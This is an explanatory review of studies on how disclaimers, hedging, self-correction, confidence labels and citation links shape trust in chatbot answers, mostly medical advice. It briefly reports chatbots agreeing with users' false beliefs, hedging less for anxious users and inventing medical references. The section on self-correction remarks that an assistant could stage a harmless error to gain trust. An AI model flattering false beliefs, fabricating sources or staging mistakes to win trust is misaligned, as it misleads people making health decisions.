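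So if a chatbot is right 90% of the time in both cases, a sensible person follows its advice to go to hospital but doesn't rely on its advice to stay at home. This may be partly why participants in Landrum and colleagues' experiment were so wary of the reassuring advice about chest discomfort. The advice was accurate, but someone who couldn't check it had good reason to hesitate.

Too much caution about AI advice can also lead to worse decisions, even among doctors. Wu and colleagues also had 101 American physicians write treatment plans for the Stanford cases, sometimes with help from GPT-5.4. The physicians did better with AI than without it, but still scored lower than many AI systems did alone. They averaged only 1.8 rounds of messages with the model per case and often left its good recommendations out of their plans. If they had included everything it recommended, their plans would have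 scored higher than they did, and higher than the model's answers. Like the members of the public in the Oxford experiment, the physicians had good advice and didn't use it, although they had the training to judge it.

The harm from distrusting a chatbot depends on what people would do instead. Wu and colleagues calculated that doing nothing would risk severe harm in 37% of their cases, more than following any of the AI systems they tested. For a patient who must wait months for a specialist, ignoring a chatbot could be the more dangerous choice. Someone who can see a doctor tomorrow, or who would look up their symptoms on a good health website instead, loses much less by ignoring it.

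## Disclaimers, tentative wording and self-correction

A chatbot rarely shows which of its answers need checking. A reliability signal is anything accompanying an answer that indicates how likely it is to be right, and the easiest signals to add are words. A chatbot can display a permanent warning, express uncertainty about a particular answer, or take back something it said earlier. All of these can make people more cautious, but caution about right answers is a drawback. A signal improves discernment only if it lowers trust in wrong answers more than in right ones.

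### Permanent disclaimers

In January 2026, ChatGPT displayed a notice that it can make mistakes and suggested that users check important information. The same notice appears with right and wrong answers, so readers can't use it to tell which ones to doubt. In the formula *kE* + *b*, *b* is a bonus that every answer receives. A disclaimer should lower *b* but leave discernment unchanged, unless it prompts people to check.

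A warning may not even lower *b* by much. Before comparing a chatbot with a scientist, the same researchers tested a warning on 508 other German adults. Everyone read a finished chat in which "ChatAI" answered questions about nanoparticles in sunscreen. About half also read that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and that the quality of its answers might suffer. Those who read the warning rated the chatbot's trustworthiness about 0.14 standard deviations lower and the information's credibility about 0.12 lower, but neither difference was significant (p = 0.114 and p = 0.152). They also found the chatbot slightly less objective, but the effect was smaller than the minimum the researchers had set in advance.

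Each group had about 250 people, so the true effects could still be as large as 0.3 standard deviations. Many participants also seem to have missed or forgotten the warning, since 55% failed a question about whether they had received information on the data sources. Excluding them didn't produce a significant effect either, but only about 230 participants remained. Someone who sees the same line under every chat probably gives it even less attention.

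Everything ChatAI said about sunscreen was true, so a more effective warning would only have made people doubt accurate information. The experiment suggests that a generic disclaimer has little effect, but it doesn't show whether that effect is smaller for right answers than for wrong ones. Liao and Sundar, whose chatbot gave only false advice, also found that a sign about checking made little difference on its own.

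### Tentative replies that still sounded confident

Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, studied the effects of disclaimers and tone together in both accurate and inaccurate medical advice. They asked 115 people, mostly in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, to judge 15 short exchanges. An AI tool wrote three replies for each of five problems: chest pain, a rash, a headache with disturbed vision, heartburn and a child with a high fever. Ten replies were accurate and five were inaccurate. Eight sounded confident and seven tentative, and seven carried a disclaimer.

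People trusted the inaccurate replies about 2 points less than the accurate ones on a 7-point scale, which is a large difference. But between 11% and 36% of participants, depending on the reply, called an inaccurate reply accurate. They made this mistake most often with a reply that attributed a headache with disturbed vision to eye strain or dehydration and recommended rest and water.

Participants thought the tentative replies sounded confident too. The table gives averages on a scale from 1 to 7, calculated from the published ratings of each reply.

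| Type of reply | Number of replies | "Sounds confident" | "I would follow the advice" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, confident wording | 5 | 5.39 | 5.10 |
| Accurate, tentative wording | 5 | 5.33 | 5.16 |
| Inaccurate, confident wording | 3 | 4.01 | 2.62 |
| Inaccurate, tentative wording | 2 | 4.10 | 3.73 |

How confident a reply seemed to readers depended on its accuracy and hardly at all on its wording. Perhaps people who agreed with a reply rated it highly on everything. The tentative wording may also have been too mild to notice. "It's probably just eye strain" contains a hedge but is still reassuring, and the researchers didn't check beforehand whether readers could tell the two tones apart.

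People were more willing to follow bad advice when it was worded tentatively, with an average of 3.73 against 2.62 for confident wording, but the wording may not explain the gap because the replies differed in much more than tone. One confident reply told a person with heartburn to ignore it because heartburn is never dangerous, which is easier to reject than a plausible guess about eye strain.

The same problem affects the disclaimers. Six of the ten accurate replies had one, but only one of the five inaccurate replies did, so comparing replies with and without disclaimers largely means comparing accurate advice with inaccurate advice. The share of people who would seek a second opinion ranged from 50% to 89% with a disclaimer and from 41% to 88% without. The wording of the disclaimers also varied. To separate the effects of accuracy, tone and disclaimers, the researchers would have needed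 eight replies per medical problem, one for each combination, instead of three.

Everyone also saw the replies in the same order, so people may have become more suspicious, or more tired, as they went along. Denecke and Gabarron judged the accuracy of the replies themselves, using standard medical knowledge, and no clinician checked their labels. The labels are probably reliable for clear cases like the advice to ignore heartburn, but less so for borderline ones, where a participant who disagreed may have had good reason to. Denecke and Gabarron describe their results as exploratory, and the design can't show whether tone or disclaimers had an effect.

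### "I'm not sure, but..."

Two years earlier, *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reported a much stronger test. The researchers gave 404 Americans eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. Most participants also saw answers attributed to a fictional search engine, "AI System A". The answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and half were wrong.

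One group saw the AI's answers unchanged. For two other groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or in a general form ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge was no more likely on a wrong answer than on a right one. A fourth group saw no AI answers. The table shows how often people's final answers matched the AI's. For the fourth group, this is how often people reached the same answer on their own.

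| Group | Agreed when AI was right | Agreed when AI was wrong | Participants' answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 88.5% | 67.0% | 63.9% |
| AI with general hedges | 88.7% | 59.9% | 67.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 90.2% | 52.2% | 72.8% |
| No AI | 77.9% | 35.3% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges lowered participants' agreement with wrong answers by about 15 points without lowering their agreement with right ones, and significantly raised their overall accuracy. A good signal should have this effect, but the result is surprising because the hedges contained no information about which answers were wrong.

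This is probably because people could look things up. In the first-person group, 34% said they had searched the internet when the answer was hedged, compared with 23% when it wasn't. Searching usually confirms a right answer and gives people a chance to catch a wrong one, so a hedge can help just by prompting a search. First-person hedges also seem to have made people warier of answers without a hedge, since this group did better than the unhedged group even on wrong answers that sounded certain.

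Kim and colleagues conclude that first-person wording matters, because general hedges had no significant effect on accuracy. This conclusion is less well supported than the main result, since accuracy didn't differ significantly between the two hedged groups. When a general hedge appeared, it changed people's answers at least as much as a first-person one did.

The benefit also depended on how often the AI was wrong. Within the first-person group, a hedge raised people's accuracy by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 3.7 points when the AI was right. At those rates, the gains and losses from random hedges cancel out when the AI answers about 69% of questions correctly, and above that the hedges do harm. For general hedges, the gain was 15.2 points and the loss was 11.7, which puts the limit at about 57%. These limits are rough, because they come from an unplanned analysis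 of only four right and four wrong answers. But many chatbots are right more often than either limit, so hedging at random would make their users' answers less accurate.

Even when the AI hedged, people who used it were no more accurate than people who didn't, 93% of whom had searched the internet. First-person hedges also lowered people's intention to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5, although their beliefs about its competence and honesty hardly changed. One participant found the system "very non-committal".

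The exact phrase also matters. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), 4% of people relied on a trivia answer that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". These shares are far more extreme than the ones Kim and colleagues found, probably because people had only the phrase to judge by, whereas Copilot's answers came with explanations and links.

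### Lost between the model and the reader

Hedges would be more useful if they appeared mainly on wrong answers. The probabilities a language model assigns to possible answers before producing one could help place them, because they are a rough guide to whether its answer is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of this information reaches readers. Across their main experiments, 301 people read a model's explanations of its answers and estimated the probability that each answer was correct.

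The researchers measured how often a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. The models' internal probabilities ranked the right answer higher about 75% to 78% of the time, but readers' estimates did so only about 59% to 60% of the time. On multiple-choice questions, readers also overestimated how often the models were right. The explanations evidently sounded much the same whether the model gave one answer a high probability or was close to guessing.

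In a second set of experiments, the models' explanations began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". Readers' confidence closely followed these phrases. Long explanations (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model) also raised confidence more than short ones (24 to 34 words), and answers with only the opening phrase raised it least. But longer explanations didn't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. By the measure above, readers scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with no explanation.

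Much like Chat A in the invented example, longer answers make people trust everything more without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Length also matters when comparing conversations with pages, because a chatbot that answers in three paragraphs may gain trust from the length alone. When an answer is doubtful, a long explanation can restore some of the trust that the hedge was meant to reduce.

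Steyvers and colleagues then simulated what would happen if the phrase matched the model's internal confidence. They kept only the ratings in which it happened to match, for example "I am not sure" on an answer to which the model had given a low probability. In this subset, readers' estimates were closer to the truth and better separated right answers from wrong ones. No participant used an assistant that always hedged in the right places, so the result can't show whether people would learn to rely on such hedges, or how they would treat the mistakes that remained.

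Better estimates didn't lead to better decisions, either. In the multiple-choice experiments, people also gave their own answers, which were no more accurate when the wording matched the model's confidence. Participants mostly lacked the specialist knowledge to do better. When they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Hedges are of little use to people who have no other way to find the answer, whereas Kim and colleagues' participants could search the web when they had doubts.

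The models in this research are old, but language models still have difficulty putting uncertainty into words. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compared several measures of confidence on 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages. The models' internal probabilities matched their accuracy best, followed by hedging phrases and then by percentages the models stated outright. The match was better in English than in the other languages.

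Readers also disagree about what phrases expressing confidence or doubt mean. Terranova and colleagues had native speakers give the lowest and highest probability that each phrase conveyed, and the average range was between 22 and 29 percentage points wide, depending on the language. Japanese speakers read less certainty into highly confident phrases than speakers of the other languages did, while Italian and Hindi speakers read more certainty into the most doubtful ones. A translated hedge may therefore be a stronger or weaker warning than the original.

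Models may also hedge less when people most need to know that an answer is uncertain. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites research that found language models were less likely to explain probabilities when a situation was more severe or the user sounded anxious. A frightened patient could therefore get a more definite answer than a calm patient who asked the same question.

### Hedging in the right places

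*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) directly tested how much the placement of hedges matters. In its puzzle task, one partner sees a target pattern and describes the pieces, and an AI worker selects and places them. The describer can't see what the worker has done and must rely on its message. In the study, 210 people in Britain read recorded exchanges with GPT-4.1 and said whether they would accept each move or step in. Only about 36% of the moves were correct.

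Each participant saw a single version of the worker's messages. In one version, the researchers, who knew the correct pieces, added hedges to about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. In another, they added a hedge wherever the model's estimate of its own uncertainty was high.

| Worker's message | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79% | 78% |
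| With a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| With description, and hedges on wrong moves only | 74% | 36% |
| With description, and hedges where the model was unsure | 60% | 50% |

The original messages gave people no way to tell right moves from wrong ones. With perfectly placed hedges, people could tell them apart about as well as another group who could see the board. Hedges based on the model's own uncertainty looked the same and lowered its apparent confidence just as much, but compared with the description alone, they reduced acceptance of right moves more than of wrong ones. This decline in people's ability to tell right moves from wrong ones was not statistically significant (p = 0.14), but the difference between the two kinds of hedging was.

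This is because the model's estimate predicted its mistakes poorly. Only 69% of the moves it flagged were wrong, compared with 64% of all moves. Acceptance fell from 87% to 49% for correct moves that it flagged, and rose slightly, from 56% to 62%, for wrong moves that it didn't flag. That rise could be due to chance, but it points to the risk that when only some answers are hedged, people may assume the others are correct.

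The experiment used early, difficult moves, on which the model's uncertainty was useless, although it was of some use across the whole set of recordings. A better-calibrated model would presumably produce results between those in the last two rows of the table. Participants also judged recorded moves rather than finishing a puzzle of their own.

The precise description may be the more practical technique. The model needed no self-knowledge to name the piece it had placed, yet naming it cut acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points without reducing acceptance of right ones, because people could compare the description with what they had asked for. A health chatbot could similarly restate which symptoms it had taken into account. In the Oxford experiment by Bean and colleagues, where people often left out symptoms, this might have revealed what was missing.

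By default, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 hedged in under 1% of turns in the puzzle task. They asked for clarification more often, in 3.5% of turns for GPT-4.1, 6.2% for GPT-5.5 and 16.7% for GPT-5. Developers can also show uncertainty without changing an answer's wording. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) did this with scores and highlighted words, for medical questions like those Kim and colleagues used.

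### Chatbots that correct themselves

A correction is more specific than a hedge because it identifies the wrong answer and gives the right one. Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, studied how corrections affect trust in a chatbot. They recruited 120 people, but the published tests cover about 102. Each participant chatted with Drew, a friendly chatbot that asked about their day and their favourite dish. Drew then made a false claim about health, for example that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. After more small talk, the participant received a correction from Drew, from a web page, or from a second chatbot called Dr. Kerry.

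All three corrections worked about equally well. Belief in the false claim fell by 2.8 points on a 7-point scale when Drew gave the correction, 3.0 when Dr. Kerry did and 2.6 with the web page. However, people's opinion of Drew afterwards varied with the source of the correction.

| Who corrected the error | Drew's trustworthiness, 1 to 7 | Drew's expertise, 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Drew | 5.59 | 5.52 |
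| Dr. Kerry | 4.79 | 4.72 |
| Web page | 4.76 | 4.78 |

Sen and Lee conclude that only self-correction left Drew's credibility undamaged. Participants rated Drew higher when it corrected itself than when it didn't. But nobody rated Drew's trustworthiness before the error, and Drew made an error in all three groups, so trust may have fallen in every group and fallen least in the one where Drew corrected itself. Some participants said that self-correction had strengthened their trust, which is weak evidence that their trust rose.

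Whether the extra trust was deserved depends on what the correction revealed. Every participant encountered the same chatbot and the same mistake, but in two of the groups someone else had to point it out, so people could reasonably conclude that Drew hadn't noticed. A chatbot that finds its own errors is more useful. Suppose an assistant gets 20 answers in 100 wrong, later retracts half of those, and never retracts a correct one. Of the 90 remaining answers, 80 are correct, or 89%, compared with 80% if it never corrected itself. Users are right to trust the self-correcting assistant's remaining answers more.

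Drew could not detect its own mistakes, and the researchers had planned both the error and the correction. Participants couldn't know this, and several concluded from the correction that Drew would catch later mistakes. One said that Drew "learns and updates his sources when he is wrong". Their reasoning was sensible, but it led them to trust this chatbot more than it deserved. Even with a real chatbot, one retraction is weak evidence of reliability, because it doesn't show how many errors the chatbot missed.

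Some of the gain may have come from explaining the facts rather than from admitting a mistake. The correction was a short discussion that included evidence and questions about the participant's reasoning. When Dr. Kerry led that discussion, people rated Dr. Kerry 5.29 for trustworthiness and 5.59 for expertise, close to the self-correcting Drew's ratings. An experiment in which Drew corrected a common misconception that it had never endorsed would separate the two explanations.

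Outside the laboratory, a chatbot often retracts a claim because the user has objected. How strongly the retraction suggests an error depends on the model. In the reasoning experiments by Jones and colleagues, models sometimes gave up a false answer they were defending but almost never a true one, so a retraction almost always meant that the answer was false. The warm models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained were more inclined to agree with users' false beliefs, so their retractions might only mean that the user had objected. People who trust a model more whenever it retracts a claim would do so with both kinds of model.

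Sen and Lee also cite earlier research in which people judged agents that corrected their own errors to be more capable than agents that made none. If the same is true of chatbots, a developer could gain trust by having an assistant make a harmless mistake early on and then correct it.

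## Confidence labels and source links

Besides its wording, a chatbot can show reliability signals next to an answer, such as a "high confidence" label or links to web pages. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) studied both with interviews, a survey and a large experiment.

In the survey of 1,000 Americans who used AI at least once a month, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot wasn't confident about health or medical advice, compared with 59% for everyday information. But asking a chatbot about its confidence was among the least common ways of checking an answer. People more often looked for further information online or reviewed the chatbot's sources.

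### Confidence signals and correctness

In the experiment, 5,151 American AI users each saw one screenshot of a phone chat in which someone asked how to care for a snake plant, how fast a pushed block accelerates, or how much labetalol to take for high blood pressure. The answer was either right or wrong. The wrong plant answer recommended watering every day, and the wrong drug answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg.

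Some screenshots had no signal, and some had only source icons. The others showed high or low confidence in one of four ways: a small text label, a more prominent bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), or source icons with a sentence saying, for example, that plant experts agreed. High and low confidence appeared with both right and wrong answers, so the signal did not indicate whether an answer was correct.

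About 4,100 people saw a confidence signal. They rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 when the signal was high and 3.62 when it was low. Their ratings averaged 3.77 for right answers and 3.62 for wrong ones (3.78 and 3.63 in the full sample). Both differences are small, about a sixth of a standard deviation. The signal affected ratings as much as correctness did because people were so poor at recognising errors.

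The signal's effect didn't differ significantly between right and wrong answers. This fits the pattern of Chat A in the invented example, although the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 0.1 points between the two effects.

The effect of high or low confidence on perceived accuracy didn't differ significantly between topics, although Warren and colleagues suggest that confidence signals worked less well for medical questions. People did rate the medical answers as less accurate overall (3.60, compared with 3.73 for gardening and 3.75 for mathematics).

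The researchers then told participants whether the answer had been right. Among people who had seen a confidence signal, trust in the chatbot rose by 0.45 points on a 5-point scale if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 points if it was wrong. In the full sample, trust now differed by almost two standard deviations between people who got a right answer and people who got a wrong one, and the type of signal no longer made a significant difference.

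The fall was about three times as large as the rise, but that alone doesn't show that people overreacted to a single mistake, because people who expect a right answer learn more from a wrong one. If someone thinks the chance of a right answer is *p*, the possible rise and fall in their trust should balance on average, so *p* × rise = (1 − *p*) × fall. A fall three times the size of the rise fits a *p* of about 75%, which is a reasonable expectation of a chatbot. This is only a rough comparison, since a 5-point rating isn't a probability.

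Average trust also fell more among people who had seen high confidence (0.57 points) than among those who had seen low confidence (0.41). Warren and colleagues conclude that confident errors are especially damaging and that cautious signals may be preferable. At least part of the difference probably arose because high confidence had initially raised people's trust, so their trust had further to fall.

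Participants judged a single screenshot, couldn't open any links and didn't have to act on the answer. They had little reason to study the signal and no chance to learn from feedback over repeated use how reliable it was. Four of the six researchers did the work at Meta, which has its own AI chatbot and therefore had a commercial interest in the subject, though it isn't obvious which result would have suited the company.

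### What people think "85% confident" means

Before the experiment, the researchers interviewed eight AI users aged 16 to 29 and showed them designs for confidence signals. All eight wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what a percentage meant. The table applies their interpretations to an answer about a drug dose.

| What "85% confident" might mean | What it would imply about the answer |
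|---|---|
| The answer has an 85% chance of being right | About one such answer in seven is wrong |
| 85% of the answer is accurate | Part of it is wrong, possibly the dose |
| 85% of the answer is based on the cited source | The rest has no support, and the source may be wrong too |
| The chatbot has already checked the answer | The user doesn't need to check it |

Several participants switched between meanings of confidence during the interview. One participant said that a very confident answer meant the chatbot had double-checked it, "So I wouldn't need to do that". This interpretation is the most dangerous, because it leads people to treat a warning of a 15% chance of error as a reason not to check.

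Most of the eight preferred percentages to labels such as "high" because percentages seemed more exact. But in the experiment, percentages produced the lowest initial trust, significantly lower than text labels. This average combines people who saw 85% with people who saw 30%, and 30% may sound much worse than "low confidence". If an answer has a 30% chance of being right, people should trust it less.

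### When a confidence label helps

A model's confidence is well calibrated if it matches how often the model is right. For example, 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence should be correct. The labels in the experiment were unrelated to whether the answers were correct, so the experiment could show that labels change trust but not whether a well-calibrated label would help.

Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions, gets 70 right and labels half of its answers "high confidence" and half "low confidence". If the labels are informative, 90% of the high-confidence answers and 50% of the low-confidence ones are right. If the labels are unrelated to accuracy, 70% are right in both groups. Suppose also that, in either case, users accept 80% of the high-confidence answers and 50% of the low-confidence ones.

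| Invented example | Informative label | Unrelated label |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers labelled high / low | 45 / 25 | 35 / 35 |
| Wrong answers labelled high / low | 5 / 25 | 15 / 15 |
| Share of right answers accepted | 69% | 65% |
| Share of wrong answers accepted | 55% | 65% |

The informative label helps users accept right answers more often than wrong ones, even if they know nothing about the subject. The unrelated label can only change how much they trust all the answers. If the assistant labelled every answer "high", users would accept 80% of answers, whether right or wrong.

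An informative label also makes checking more efficient. Suppose a user looks up only the 50 low-confidence answers and always finds the truth. The informative label leaves 5 errors among the unchecked answers, while the unrelated label leaves 15 after the same amount of work.

To help users decide which answers to check, confidence labels have to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Good calibration doesn't guarantee this. An assistant that labels every answer "70% confident" is perfectly calibrated if 70% of its answers are right, but users still can't tell which ones are more likely to be wrong.

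Poor calibration can do harm even when the assistant's accuracy stays the same. *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 126 people identified cities from photographs with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The researchers varied only the AI's stated confidence.

| AI's average stated confidence | Participants adopted its advice | Gain in participants' accuracy |
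|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 points |

People followed more wrong advice when the AI was overconfident and rejected more right advice when it was underconfident. Only about 26% noticed the overconfidence and 29% the underconfidence. These results are evidence against making labels cautious as a general rule, as Warren and colleagues suggest, because people gained least from the underconfident AI. Cautious labels make more sense where accepting a wrong answer is much worse than rejecting a right one, as with a drug dose.

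In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave them feedback during practice. This time, about three-quarters recognised the poor calibration. But they also trusted the AI's predictions less, although these were as accurate as before. Participants' own results did not improve significantly.

### Can models supply useful confidence ratings?

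*Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (Mariya, 2026) tested two small open models on medical exam questions. On 2,816 English questions, Qwen2.5-7B gave its chosen answers an average probability of 95% but was right only 56% of the time. About a third of the answers it rated above 99% were wrong.

Researchers often summarise such gaps as the expected calibration error. They sort the answers into groups by confidence, measure the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

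ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ / *n*) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here *n*ₘ is the number of answers in group *m* and *n* is the total number of answers. For Qwen, the error was about 39 percentage points. Mariya reduced it to 7 points by dividing the model's scores for the answer options by a fixed number, chosen using a separate set of questions. This makes the probabilities less extreme without changing which answer the model picks.

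A low calibration error can mislead, as it does for the second model, Jais. The same correction cut its error from 24 points to 4, but mostly by moving its confidence close to its low average accuracy on nearly every question. Its confidence still did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. On the measure Steyvers and colleagues used, where guessing scores 50%, Jais scored only 60%. Qwen scored 73%, close to the older models they tested on other subjects.

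Qwen's ranking was good enough to be useful. If it had answered only the 20% of questions on which it was most confident, its error rate would have fallen from 44% to 10%, but the other 80% would have gone unanswered. Both models are much smaller than the leading ones, so these error rates are weak evidence about today's popular chatbots.

Confidence may be least informative on the hardest medical questions. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) tried to improve the confidence two other small models expressed about medical images. On questions that required several steps of clinical reasoning, their stated confidence still didn't meaningfully separate right answers from wrong ones. All the questions had clearly right or wrong answers, whereas a real answer about symptoms can be partly right, which makes calibration harder.

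### Declining to answer

A model can also decline to answer when it doesn't know. Ordinary exams discourage this because guessing can earn points that a blank can't. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Artificial Analysis' test of factual knowledge in health, law and other fields, calculates a net score by subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, so a model loses no points for declining.

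Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67, and answers 79% of the questions correctly. It must therefore get about 12% wrong and decline or only partly answer the remaining 9% or so. So when it doesn't give the right answer, it gives a wrong one more than half of the time, compared with 4% of the time for two versions of Gemini 4.

The fact that a model answers at all can be a sign to users that the answer is reliable. About 87% of Fable's attempted answers are right, excluding partial ones. Suppose another model answers 60% of the questions correctly and gives a wrong answer to 4% of the rest. It gets 1.6% of all questions wrong, so 97% of its attempted answers are right. It also leaves over 38% of the questions unanswered, which is better only if people have somewhere else to ask.

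A model can also get a low rate of wrong answers by often declining to answer. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model that presumably knows much less than the leading ones, has the third-best result on this measure, at 8%.

In tests with medical questions, models varied widely in how well they recognised when information was missing. *MedLoCoMo* (2026) tested models on long medical dialogues and included questions that the records couldn't answer. Qwen3.5-27B was the best at declining these. It was also the best at answering questions about a single hospital admission, but not when the evidence was spread over several admissions. This suggests that a model can recognise when information is missing and may still fail to combine evidence from different records.

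*Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) tested whether models decline medical questions when important context is missing, as it was in many of the Oxford chats. When the researchers explicitly gave models the option to decline, most became more uncertain about their answers. That could make them safer, but only if their uncertainty rises more on questions they would get wrong; otherwise, patients would get fewer answers without any gain in safety.

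### Highlighting doubtful words

A single confidence rating doesn't show which part of an answer is doubtful. One of Warren and colleagues' interviewees suggested marking the uncertain passages. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) tested a version of this idea with 400 Americans, who earned a bonus for correct answers.

Participants first answered two difficult logic questions from a law school admission test without help. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, which was right or wrong at random, and answered again. One group saw the words the model had assigned low probability in red or pink. Another group saw a reminder to verify the information, and a third had to work out the recommended answer from the model's reasoning. The table covers cases where the advice differed from the participant's first answer.

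| Version | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 66% | 44% |
| Doubtful words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 56% |
| Answer only implied | 58% | 63% |

Highlighting helped people reject wrong advice (p = 0.01), though they also followed correct advice less often. The second effect wasn't significant on the logic questions (p = 0.1), but when participants estimated how many chickpeas or jelly beans were in a jar, the share of helpful advice they adopted in full fell from 47% to 30% (p = 0.02).

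At the rates for the logic questions, highlighting leads to more correct decisions only if the AI is right in fewer than about 56% of disagreements. As with random hedges, a good chatbot would often exceed that limit. The estimate is rough because it is based on two questions.

The method of measuring uncertainty may have been part of the problem. A model's probability for a word reflects how many other words would fit, as well as whether the claim is true. The model might assign a low probability to "roughly" before a dose because "about" would fit equally well, yet assign a high probability to the wrong number. Readers would then see the harmless word in red and the dangerous number in black. Participants knew that the colours meant uncertainty, but Bo and colleagues didn't tell them how it was calculated.

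Only the simple reminder significantly improved the balance between following right advice and following wrong advice (p = 0.04), a better result than the previous section reported for disclaimers. However, it didn't improve that balance for the jars.

Marking reliable passages along with uncertain ones doesn't seem to fully restore trust. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 American adults AI-written search results on subjects such as vaccines and inflation. Orange highlighting for uncertain passages lowered trust compared with no highlighting. A mixture of orange and green, with green for high certainty, also lowered trust, but by less. Readers may assume that text without highlighting is all reliable, so even a mostly green answer reminds them that it could contain errors.

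### Source links and explanations

Unlike confidence ratings, links can let readers find the right answer themselves. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this helps. Its 308 American participants answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. They saw answers from Theta, a fictitious AI that Chen and colleagues later used. Half of Theta's answers were wrong.

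Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links, some with both and some with neither. The table shows how often people agreed with Theta.

| Theta's answer came with | Agreed when right | Agreed when wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points |

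When answers came without explanations or sources, people agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised agreement with both. Sources raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10, which helped people tell them apart (p = 0.002). Even with sources, people accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers.

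One reason is that people usually didn't click the links. They clicked at least one in about 26% of cases, and 189 of the 308 people never clicked any. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't click. People chose whether to click, as with the optional check for Aida's advice, so the links themselves may account for only part of that difference.

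The setting also seems to affect how often people click on sources. Before the experiment, the researchers watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT. Those participants clicked on sources 64% of the time, perhaps because someone was watching.

A few of Theta's explanations contradicted themselves. One answered "yes" to the question about South America but put Brazil's population at about 213 million out of 430 million, which is roughly half. People agreed with 70% of the self-contradictory wrong answers, compared with 83% of the consistent ones. This suggests that contradictions can make readers more skeptical, but only three questions had self-contradictory explanations, and those questions may have differed in other ways.

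### Links that nobody opens

Links can raise trust even when they don't support the answer. Li and Aral added references to some of their search results and left the rest of the text unchanged. Broken, invalid or made-up references raised trust by about as much as valid ones. The effect varied by topic and wasn't significant for questions about vaccines and healthcare.

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect when 303 people asked a chatbot their own questions. Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the researchers had taken the citations at random from other people's questions. One citation raised trust as much as five. Participants checked the citations for only about 10% of the answers that had any, and those who checked more often tended to trust the answers less. They may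 have already been sceptical, or they may have noticed that the links were irrelevant.

Unlike Li and Aral, Ding and colleagues found that random citations gained less trust than valid ones. This may be because the random links came from unrelated questions, so anyone who hovered over one could see a web address on the wrong subject. A made-up reference with a plausible title is harder to recognise.

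These findings seem to conflict with the improved discernment that Kim and colleagues found because the experiments measured different things. Kim and colleagues also asked people how well Theta justified its answers. For wrong answers without an explanation, adding links raised this rating from 2.81 to 3.90 out of 7, while agreement fell from 78% to 68%. Someone who looked only at the ratings would conclude that links make wrong answers more convincing. The fall in agreement shows that links can still reduce overreliance, as long as they lead to accurate information and some people follow them.

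How often they do so in practice is less certain. Kim and colleagues cite a 2023 evaluation in which popular AI search engines often gave inaccurate sources and made statements that their sources didn't support. They also cite a case study from the same year in which ChatGPT invented medical references. When they prepared their own experiment in 2024, all the sources they got from Perplexity, an AI search engine, were real and relevant. But those sources covered only 12 general-knowledge questions, and the older findings may not apply to current chatbots, so these results don't give a reliable failure rate for medical answers today.

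A dead link is easy to detect. It takes longer to find out that a real page doesn't support the claim next to it, because the reader has to find the relevant passage and understand it. The people Warren and colleagues interviewed liked designs that showed an excerpt from the source directly in the chat. A model can invent quotations as well as references, so the excerpt would save time only if the program copied it from the page.
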